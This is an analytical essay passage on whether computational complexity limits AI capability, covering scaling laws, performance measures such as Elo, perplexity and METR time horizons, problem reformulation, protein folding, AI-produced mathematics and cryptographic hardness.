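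Algorithms do not improve this much on every problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a finding that, for problems of size one million, only 30 to 43 per cent of algorithms improved faster than hardware. Even for mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helps a shrinking share of problems, and some test problems from 2003 remained unsolved. Better algorithms may not keep lowering the base of a problem's exponential running time.

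### Problems that come in only one size

*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) explains that the ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so theorists who want to prove that chess is hard must imagine N × N boards with correspondingly more pieces. Many other tasks also come in a single size. For example, a biologist may be interested in one genome of about 3 billion letters, and an engineer in one particular chip or neural network.

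Asymptotic complexity doesn't measure how hard a single fixed problem is. Some very short program prints the right answer, so in the theorist's sense the problem takes constant time, even though finding that program is difficult.

Draughts and chess show that a problem's complexity class doesn't determine whether a particular case can be solved. On boards of growing size, both games provably require exponential time in the worst case, if chess players can't claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Yet in 2007 researchers proved that draughts on the ordinary 8 × 8 board is a draw with best play, while chess remains unsolved. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions and chess has something like 10⁴⁴, an important difference that complexity classes don't measure.

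Objectors can fairly reply that a problem of fixed size may still be too hard to solve. A computer visiting 10¹⁸ chess positions a second would need about 3 billion billion years to visit them all. A proof could skip most of them, as the draughts proof did, but nobody knows how to skip enough. Regan reports that tables of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. He argues that the theorems about large boards strongly suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary chess is hard.

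In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, considered the problem of determining who wins from a random Go position with perfect play, and by how much. The commenter would not be surprised if a quantum computer the size of the galaxy could not solve it before the heat death of the universe. This is an informed guess, because a proof about growing boards does not establish how long the standard board would take.

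### Fast methods that nobody uses

Ignoring constants can also make a method look better than it is. Theorists would call a method that takes n¹⁰ steps efficient and one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps intractable. But the exponential method is faster for every n from 2 to about 685. The n¹⁰ method becomes faster only beyond that point, where both need more than 10²⁸ steps, too many to run in practice.

The simplex method for linear programming, which dates from the 1940s, takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems but works well on most practical ones. The ellipsoid method was the first proven to solve every linear program in polynomial time. It was important in theory, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice, despite serious attempts. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a quip attributed to the computer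 scientist Alan Perlis that for every polynomial-time algorithm, there is an exponential-time one he would rather run.

Such cases also weaken the hope that a superintelligence could transform the world by discovering a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps even at n = 2, so it would be useless.

### When speed decides the outcome

Whether a faster machine can finish a task of fixed size depends on the shortfall, which is the number of steps the task needs divided by the number the current machine can run in the time available. A millionfold speed-up is enough if the shortfall is less than a million, whether the underlying problem is easy or NP-hard. One linear program with 29 million variables took 139 days when first solved in 2009. Koch and colleagues report that newer software on a larger computer solved it in 16.5 hours,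 a constant-factor speed-up of about 200.

By contrast, a standard 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need 11 million years. Only a better attack could make much difference. For most of the tasks people worry about, such as designing a much better chip, nobody has measured how far current machines fall short, so neither side can say how much extra speed would achieve.

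In a contest, a machine needs only to do better than its opponent, as Aaronson observed of robots and people. If two chess programs use the same method and one is a thousand times faster, the faster one searches further ahead and has an advantage, even though both are very far from perfect play.

Speed helps much less when an opponent can make the problem larger with little extra computation. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, so twenty more bits cancel a millionfold speed-up. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in the widely used AES cipher makes encryption about 40 per cent slower, but multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸.

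## Does AI performance grow only with the logarithm of compute?

An exhaustive chess search looks ahead by a number of moves proportional to the logarithm of the machine's speed. Some critics suspect that AI as a whole works like this, so that each further step in ability takes, say, ten times as much computation as the last one. As a formula, the claim is

P = a + b log₁₀ C,

where P is performance, C is the number of arithmetic operations spent (the "compute") and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The claim is incomplete until someone chooses a scale for P and decides whether programmers may improve their methods while C grows. Much of the disagreement comes down to those two choices.

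### Felten's straight line

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the argument in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten showed a chart of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. They use the Elo scale, on which a given difference in points always means the same odds. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

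1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity grew exponentially and, according to Felten, algorithms improved at a similar pace.

Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. In that case, an exponential rise in the designer's intelligence would bring only a linear rise in its design skill, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. Having studied complexity theory in depth, he found this very plausible, but he granted that nobody could know for sure. He was disputing Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and a plausible counterexample is enough to cast doubt on that claim.

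The chart is weaker evidence about the returns to compute. It plots ratings against years, and hardware and software improved together over those years, so it can't show how much a faster machine would have raised the same program's rating.

### Scaling laws

Researchers have measured the returns more directly for language models. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell as a power of the compute:

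L = k × C^(−0.05).

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. To halve the loss, compute must grow by a factor m, where m^0.05 = 2, so m = 2²⁰, or about a million. A tenfold increase cuts the loss by only 11 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws describe predictable but very poor returns, even though people often cite them as proof that scaling works.

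The figure of a million, however, assumes that all of the loss is reducible, as Kaplan's 2020 formula does. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A 2022 DeepMind study, usually known as Chinchilla, fitted a formula that includes this minimum loss. Its formula implies that the reducible part falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.15. A later re-analysis of the same data implies an exponent of about 0.18.

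| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|--|--|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times more |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times more |
| 0.15 | 100 times more |
| 0.18 | 50 times more |

All of these are diminishing returns, but an industry can afford a hundredfold increase much more easily than a millionfold one.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Since 2024, AI companies have used more compute in two other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to success. In inference-time reasoning, a trained model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

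Ord compared the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. About 100 times more inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord extrapolated that the same gain would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, or 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase. He estimated that matching the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

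These slopes are not exponents like those in the table, and they can't continue for long, since no score exceeds 100 per cent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, success rates followed an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle and then levels off at a height that depends partly on the training method. A logarithmic law fitted to the middle of such a curve would predict success rates that are too low just before that stretch and too high after it.

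### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains the most serious reply to Felten. Each Elo rating R corresponds to a quantity called strength, equal to 10^(R/400) up to a constant, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is therefore already a logarithmic scale. If programs gain 50 points a year, their strength grows by a third each year, and after 30 years they are more than 5,000 times as strong. The same game results can be described as either linear or exponential improvement. Other measures of AI have the same problem, and progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

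Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill. Elo is convenient, but equal steps in rating may not be equal steps in anything else, such as a machine's ability to design its successor. To extend the argument beyond chess, someone would have to measure design skill on a scale that matters for the feedback loop.

Still, changing the scale doesn't change how much compute a task requires. If a program needs a thousand times more compute to go from beating a club player to beating a grandmaster, it needs that much whether we describe the gap in rating points or in odds. An objector can therefore drop the word "diminishing" and list the compute that each named task requires, and the Forethought paper's reply doesn't apply to that version of the claim. But we can't use the list to judge whether returns are diminishing overall unless we also know how far apart the tasks are in difficulty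 or value, and measuring that requires choosing a scale again.

Equal gains in performance can also differ greatly in value. A player who climbs from 400 Elo points below a fixed opponent to 400 points above raises their expected score against that opponent from 9 per cent to 91 per cent. The next 800 Elo points add less than 9 percentage points, because few games are left to win.

### Loss, accuracy, Elo and time horizons

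| Measure | What an equal step means | Main weakness |
|--|--|--|
| Loss | The typical probability given to the right token rises by the same factor | Says little about which tasks a model can do |
| Accuracy | The same number of extra correct answers | Stops rising near 100 per cent |
| Elo | The odds of winning rise by the same factor | Compares players only with each other |
| Time horizon | The manageable tasks get longer by the same number of hours | Covers only the kinds of task in the test |

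Progress measured by accuracy appears to stall when a test becomes too easy. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly. The 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 closed about half of the remaining gap to that ceiling.

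METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures performance by the length of tasks instead. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, meaning that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

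On its usual scale, the horizon appears to grow exponentially. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, takes the logarithm of the horizon to get a nearly straight line before comparing it with other measures. This is a sensible way to look for changes of pace, but it shows how easily an analyst can make exponential progress look linear.

Time horizons also have weaknesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR is also running out of long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what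 METR could measure without new tasks. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. A system could achieve that and still learn slowly or lack creativity.

### What perplexity misses

An advantage of measuring loss is that the hard questions do not run out so quickly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the two contain the same information. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

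overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then the typical probability given to the right token rose from 40 per cent for GPT-4 to 47 per cent for the mathematician. That sounds trivial. Over a passage of a thousand tokens, though, the newer model gives the correct text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher. Neither number tells us how much better the model is at mathematics, and nobody could have worked that out from the loss alone.

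OpenAI and Anthropic have published their losses over time but not against compute, so outsiders can't calculate a scaling exponent from them. No one knows the floor either, which is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. If the floor is 0.6 on OpenAI's scale, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss. If it is 0.3, the same drop removed only about a quarter. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, that drop would take about 80 times more compute if the floor is 0.6, but less than seven times more if it is 0.3.

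Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this measure leaves out. The index in the table is Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

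| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

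Kaplan also warned that developers can change their loss figures by altering how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the figures. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. They still favour a perplexity limit as one limit among several.

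In 2026 loss and capability diverged in the other direction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, but two capability indices, from Epoch AI and METR, show no matching acceleration. A possible explanation from METR researchers, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that for years OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in that respect.

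The sudden drop may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then got two years of delayed improvements at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI used little test data. Whatever the cause, measured loss barely improved from 2023 to 2025 and then improved sharply, while the indices showed fast progress throughout.

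### Steady progress, and what could slow it

If compute multiplies by g each year, the logarithmic formula gives a constant yearly gain of b log₁₀ g. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which makes the yearly gain b. If growth slowed to threefold, the gain would be about half as large, and at 1.5-fold it would be less than a fifth as large. If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, each further gain of b would take about ten times as long as the last.

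If performance grows only with the logarithm of compute, progress can therefore be rapid now but will slow markedly when budgets, chips or electricity stop growing exponentially. Whether that happens soon depends on economics and engineering, and partly on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from better methods, which don't need more electricity.

Better methods seem to account for a large share of the gains. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵, so these Claude models used less than about five times as much compute. A fivefold increase would cut the reducible loss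 by only 8 per cent at an exponent of 0.05, or by about a fifth at 0.15. Raw compute per training run therefore can't account for much of the difference between GPT-4 and the models of 2026.

To find out where such gains come from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as 12 times more compute, and better model designs helped as much as 3.7 times more. These numbers may not apply to commercial models, which use millions of times more compute.

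Reinforcement learning boosted the trend further, though the effect may be temporary. Epoch AI found that the frontier of its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. In a late-2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's pace doubled once in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled once in late 2025, perhaps because each company had scaled up reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, so companies could multiply it many times without greatly raising the total. Once it takes up a large share, as Ord argued, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and poor returns matter much more.

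### Do these curves reveal exponential search?

In chess, the exponential growth of the search tree is a good, though partial, explanation of why playing strength rises with the logarithm of compute. Ken Thompson's experiments with the program Belle in the early 1980s found that looking one move further ahead added roughly 200 Elo points at the depths he tested. With alpha-beta pruning at its best, each extra move multiplies the work by about six, so a tenfold speed-up adds about 1.3 moves, or some 250 points.

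But the same line can appear without a tree. Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the result is the same if each player simply draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws is twice as likely to hold the highest number, so strength is proportional to compute. On the Elo scale, this becomes a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with about 120 points for each doubling.

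Averages over many tasks can also produce slow curves. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. On a test whose problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly. If more of the problems have p close to zero, the decline is slower still. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), used this reasoning to explain why scores on whole benchmarks improve slowly with repeated sampling even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

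A similar explanation may apply to pretraining. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely. A model that learns the most common skills first gains less from each new one, even if it is no harder to learn than the last, because it is needed less often. If the skills' frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss.

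Even taken at face value, a scaling law implies that the compute needed to reach a reducible loss of E grows polynomially in 1/E. With an exponent of 0.05, it is proportional to (1/E)²⁰. That is very steep growth, but it is exponential only if we measure the task by the number of times the loss has to halve. Complexity theorists must likewise choose how to measure the size of a problem before they can call the problem intractable.

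## Can a machine avoid a hard problem instead of solving it?

A hardness result covers one precisely stated problem, but solving a looser version is often enough for the person who faces it. A delivery company, for example, wants cheap deliveries and has little need for proof that its route is the shortest possible. Reformulation means replacing a problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. Engineers do this all the time, so the complexity objection is strong only where no easier substitute will do.

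### Settling for less than the theorem covers

Suppose an operator must choose which of 100 parcels to load onto a cargo plane with a weight limit, so that the cargo is worth as much as possible. The general problem is NP-hard, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose. But if the operator will accept a cargo worth up to 1 per cent less than the best, a program can find one quickly. If the most valuable parcel is worth v, the program rounds every value down to a multiple of v/10,000. Each parcel then counts for a whole number of units between 0 and 10,000, and all 100 add up to at most a million units. The program takes the parcels one at a time and keeps a table of the lightest load that reaches each total. This takes about 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second on a computer that runs a billion steps a second. Rounding loses less than v/10,000 per parcel, and so less than v/100 altogether.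 If the plane can lift any single parcel, the best cargo is worth at least v, so the loss is less than 1 per cent of the best value.

Some problems are hard even to approximate. In a network of acquaintances, for example, it is NP-hard to estimate even very roughly the size of the largest group whose members all know one another.

Programs can also save time by accepting a small risk of error. To test whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, software runs a series of quick checks, each using a random number. A number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes 40 checks is less than one in 10²⁴. A polynomial-time test that never errs has existed since 2002, but it is slower. Most theorists expect that randomness alone cannot make an exponentially hard problem easy, so it helps less with hard problems than approximation does.

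Typical inputs often have structure that the worst ones lack. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program turned a benchmark problem about satellites into a logical formula with nearly 20 million variables. Deciding whether such formulas can be made true was the first problem proved NP-complete. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice.

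A theorem that limits general methods may not apply to a specialised one. A program that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because there are n! possible orders and each comparison has only two outcomes. For a billion items, that is about 28 billion comparisons. But if the items are people's ages in whole years, a program can count the people of each age in one pass through the list, then write out the ages in order. The theorem doesn't apply to this program because it never compares one item with another.

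Replacing the problem altogether saves the most work. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message can try to break the cipher, or can get the text before the sender encrypts it. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency planted hardware in computers it had intercepted in the post, tapped cables between data centres and obtained keys through legal orders. A stronger cipher doesn't make any of these methods harder.

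### Changing the environment

A warehouse owner can mark the floor so that robots don't have to work out their position from camera images. The general vision problem is still just as hard, but the robots no longer need to solve it.

Similarly, a machine can control a process that is too unstable to predict. Gwern cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a talk John von Neumann gave about the weather around 1950. Von Neumann proposed to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

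Controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it, as a metre-long rod balanced on its end illustrates. While the rod is nearly upright, any error in the estimate of its tilt grows as e^(λt), where λ = √(3g/2L), g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the rod. For this rod, λ is about 3.8 per second, so the error grows tenfold every 0.6 seconds. Forecasting the tilt ten seconds ahead would require measuring the starting tilt about 50 million billion times more precisely than the forecast itself needs to be. Each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by only 0.6 seconds. A controller that checks the rod ten times a second and nudges its base can work with far less precise measurements, because the error grows by less than half between checks. Its total work rises only in proportion to the time the rod must stay up. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by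 design, and their computers keep them flying in the same way.

However, control requires some power over the process. Forecasters have become much better at predicting storms since von Neumann's talk, but nobody can steer one. Some hard problems, such as finding the best move in a difficult Go position, involve no process to stabilise.

### Protein structures without simulated folding

Naam's two examples of exponential difficulty, protein folding and computational chemistry, have fared differently since 2014.

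A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 links in a chain could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In the 1990s, theorists proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard in simplified models that place the chain on a grid. These theorems cover every possible sequence, including those that no organism makes. Real proteins often fold in under a second, and natural selection tends to remove those that fold unreliably, so real proteins are unusually easy cases of the problem.

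AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, uses this history. It first looks up relatives of a protein in other species and lines up their sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so paired changes are clues to which parts of the chain lie close together. A neural network, trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged. It then positions the amino acids in space, feeds the result back in several times to refine it, and estimates how accurate each part is likely to be. In the 2020 round of the field's blind competition, its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

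AlphaFold 2 therefore solved a different problem from the one in the theorems. It estimated what shape a protein with such relatives would have, rather than searching for the shape with the lowest energy. This shortcut took a lot of work to prepare. Every structure in the training set came from a real protein that had already folded, and experimenters had to measure the result, often with months of work.

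AlphaFold 2 left parts of the original problem unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it or why it sometimes misfolds and causes disease. It usually predicts one shape even for proteins that switch between several, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Its confidence scores were high for only 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many of the others have no fixed shape. Newer systems that learn partly from physical simulations have begun to predict the range of shapes a protein takes. The NP-hardness theorems still hold despite these advances.

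Naam's chemistry example has held up better. To calculate a molecule's energy exactly within a fixed set of orbitals, a chemist must consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. For the 30 outer electrons of benzene and a modest set of 108 orbitals, there are nearly 10³⁶ ways. Chemists use approximations instead, and in 2020 an international team compared several of the best methods on this calculation. The methods' estimates of the hardest part of the energy typically differed by about 0.15 per cent, which the team considered a large spread for methods of that quality. Neural networks can now imitate such calculations with far less computation, but they also reproduce the errors of the calculations they are trained on. There is no archive of exact answers for large molecules comparable to the 170,000 protein structures.

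### Intractable proof search and solved problems

Mathematics is a sharper test, because the hardness results are stronger and the recent successes are greater. The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo set out the pessimistic case in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*. No program can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics. Restricting the subject doesn't remove the difficulty. A program can in principle decide every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some constant c > 0, on some statements of each sufficiently large length n.

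Dean and Naibo knew that computers had already settled some open questions, but argued that these were special cases. One was about how many points can be chosen from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each side, without any three lying in a line. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous best of 496. Such a result is a claim that a certain object exists, so a search can establish it by finding one. Many famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, are claims about infinitely many cases, which no list of examples can prove. They also described the computer methods as refined brute force. They concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions, and that automated methods might not resolve a high-profile one for a long time, if ever.

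On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers solve 63 per cent of these problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

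Most of the successes did not come from searching for examples, either. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which rule out a program that settles every statement but allow one that settles some. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly one in eleven. It even proved a new limit of this kind, that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model could prove this without being able to solve every such equation itself.

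It is harder to explain why the statements that mathematicians care about turned out to be so much easier than the worst case, a possibility that Dean and Naibo had taken seriously. Mathematicians pick questions that connect with existing theory, and those connections often supply the tools for a proof.

Several of the October results seem to depend on such connections. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes his favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was stunned to find that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used the trick and two papers based on it, including one he co-wrote. Leech and colleagues report that a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which made the first major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis that autumn, describes its contribution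 as making two existing methods compatible. Sometimes the answer was already in print. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though its author hadn't realised it.

The label "brute force" therefore fits these results poorly. It was already questionable for FunSearch, which proposed and tested short programs about 2.5 million times, while the number of possible sets of points exceeded 10¹⁹⁷⁵. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took about three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

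Guidance can make such a search feasible. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a program picks each step correctly half the time but can check only finished proofs. It will need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 10³⁰. If it picks each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, it will need only about 38,000. The weaker program needs about 10 × 2¹⁰ short attempts, or roughly 10,000, if the proof divides into ten lemmas of ten steps each that it can check separately. Someone still has to think of the right lemmas, and some statements have no short proof.

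The choice of problems affects these success rates. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who curates a list of Erdős's problems, hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure ones and leave a core that marks the limits of knowledge. An AI that solves neglected problems may only be doing work that a specialist could have done in a week. But neglect can't explain the results on the 100 most-discussed problems, which many people had tried to solve. AI systems also succeeded on a test that the AI companies did not choose. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several systems ten problems from mathematicians' own research that people had already solved. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson) reports that seven of the ten received a passing grade across four systems.

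Some mathematicians deny that such proofs serve the purpose of mathematics. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that a theorem becomes part of shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. A computer-checked proof that nobody understands is enough if the purpose is to find out whether a statement is true, but it is not a successful reformulation if the purpose is human understanding. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but expected that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could apply some of them, though they might prefer to leave that work to AI too. For judging what machines can do, the truth of the results matters more than whether people can follow them.

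### Problems with no easy typical cases

So far, the successes have involved inputs that were easier than the worst case. An objector can reply that for some problems the typical input is hard too. Cryptographers look for such problems, and for some of them they can prove that typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones.

For a large prime number p and a suitable base g, calculating h = gˣ mod p (the remainder when gˣ is divided by p) is quick, but no fast method is known on ordinary computers for recovering x from h. Suppose someone had a fast program that worked for only one in every hundred values of h. They could multiply any h by gʳ for a random r, which turns it into a random value, and run the program on the result. If the program succeeded, they would subtract r from its answer to get x. They could solve any case this way after about a hundred attempts on average. So if the worst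 cases for a given p and g have no fast solution, no fast program can solve even one per cent of the cases, and a heuristic can't rely on most cases being easy. The argument doesn't show that the worst cases are hard, and cryptographers can misjudge that, as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show.

Typical cases can also be hard in problems that involve no secret keys. One example is deciding whether a random logical formula can be made true when each of its clauses contains three variables. A large formula with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable almost always can be, and one with more almost never can. Near that ratio, the exact solvers of the early 2020s had serious trouble with formulas of only a few hundred variables. Rintanen's satellite formula had tens of thousands of times more variables but was easy to solve because it described an orderly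 task.

The complexity theorist who doubted that any machine could solve a random Go position argued in an online debate with Gwern, in about 2016, that many natural problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, such as scheduling an airline's flights, proving theorems, finding bugs in software and folding proteins. The theorist accepted that constant factors and easy typical cases weaken complexity barriers. Another commenter suggested that cryptographic problems must be far harder than natural ones, since people design them to be unsolvable. The theorist thought natural problems were often harder, because a cipher's designers are restricted by having to make it easy to decrypt with the key, and natural problems don't have to meet any such requirement.

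Machines have since made great progress on at least three of the four examples. For bugs, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI is credited with most of the 2026 increase in disclosed security flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software. AI is credited with only a small part of the increase in Firefox and Microsoft products. No program can decide for every piece of software whether it is free of bugs, but an attacker needs to find only one bug.

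This progress doesn't refute the theorist, who expected computers to beat people at such tasks and claimed only that the computers' solutions would remain far from the best possible. Nobody can check that claim for flight schedules or bugs, because nobody knows the best schedule or how many bugs remain. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't limit computers to near-human ability.

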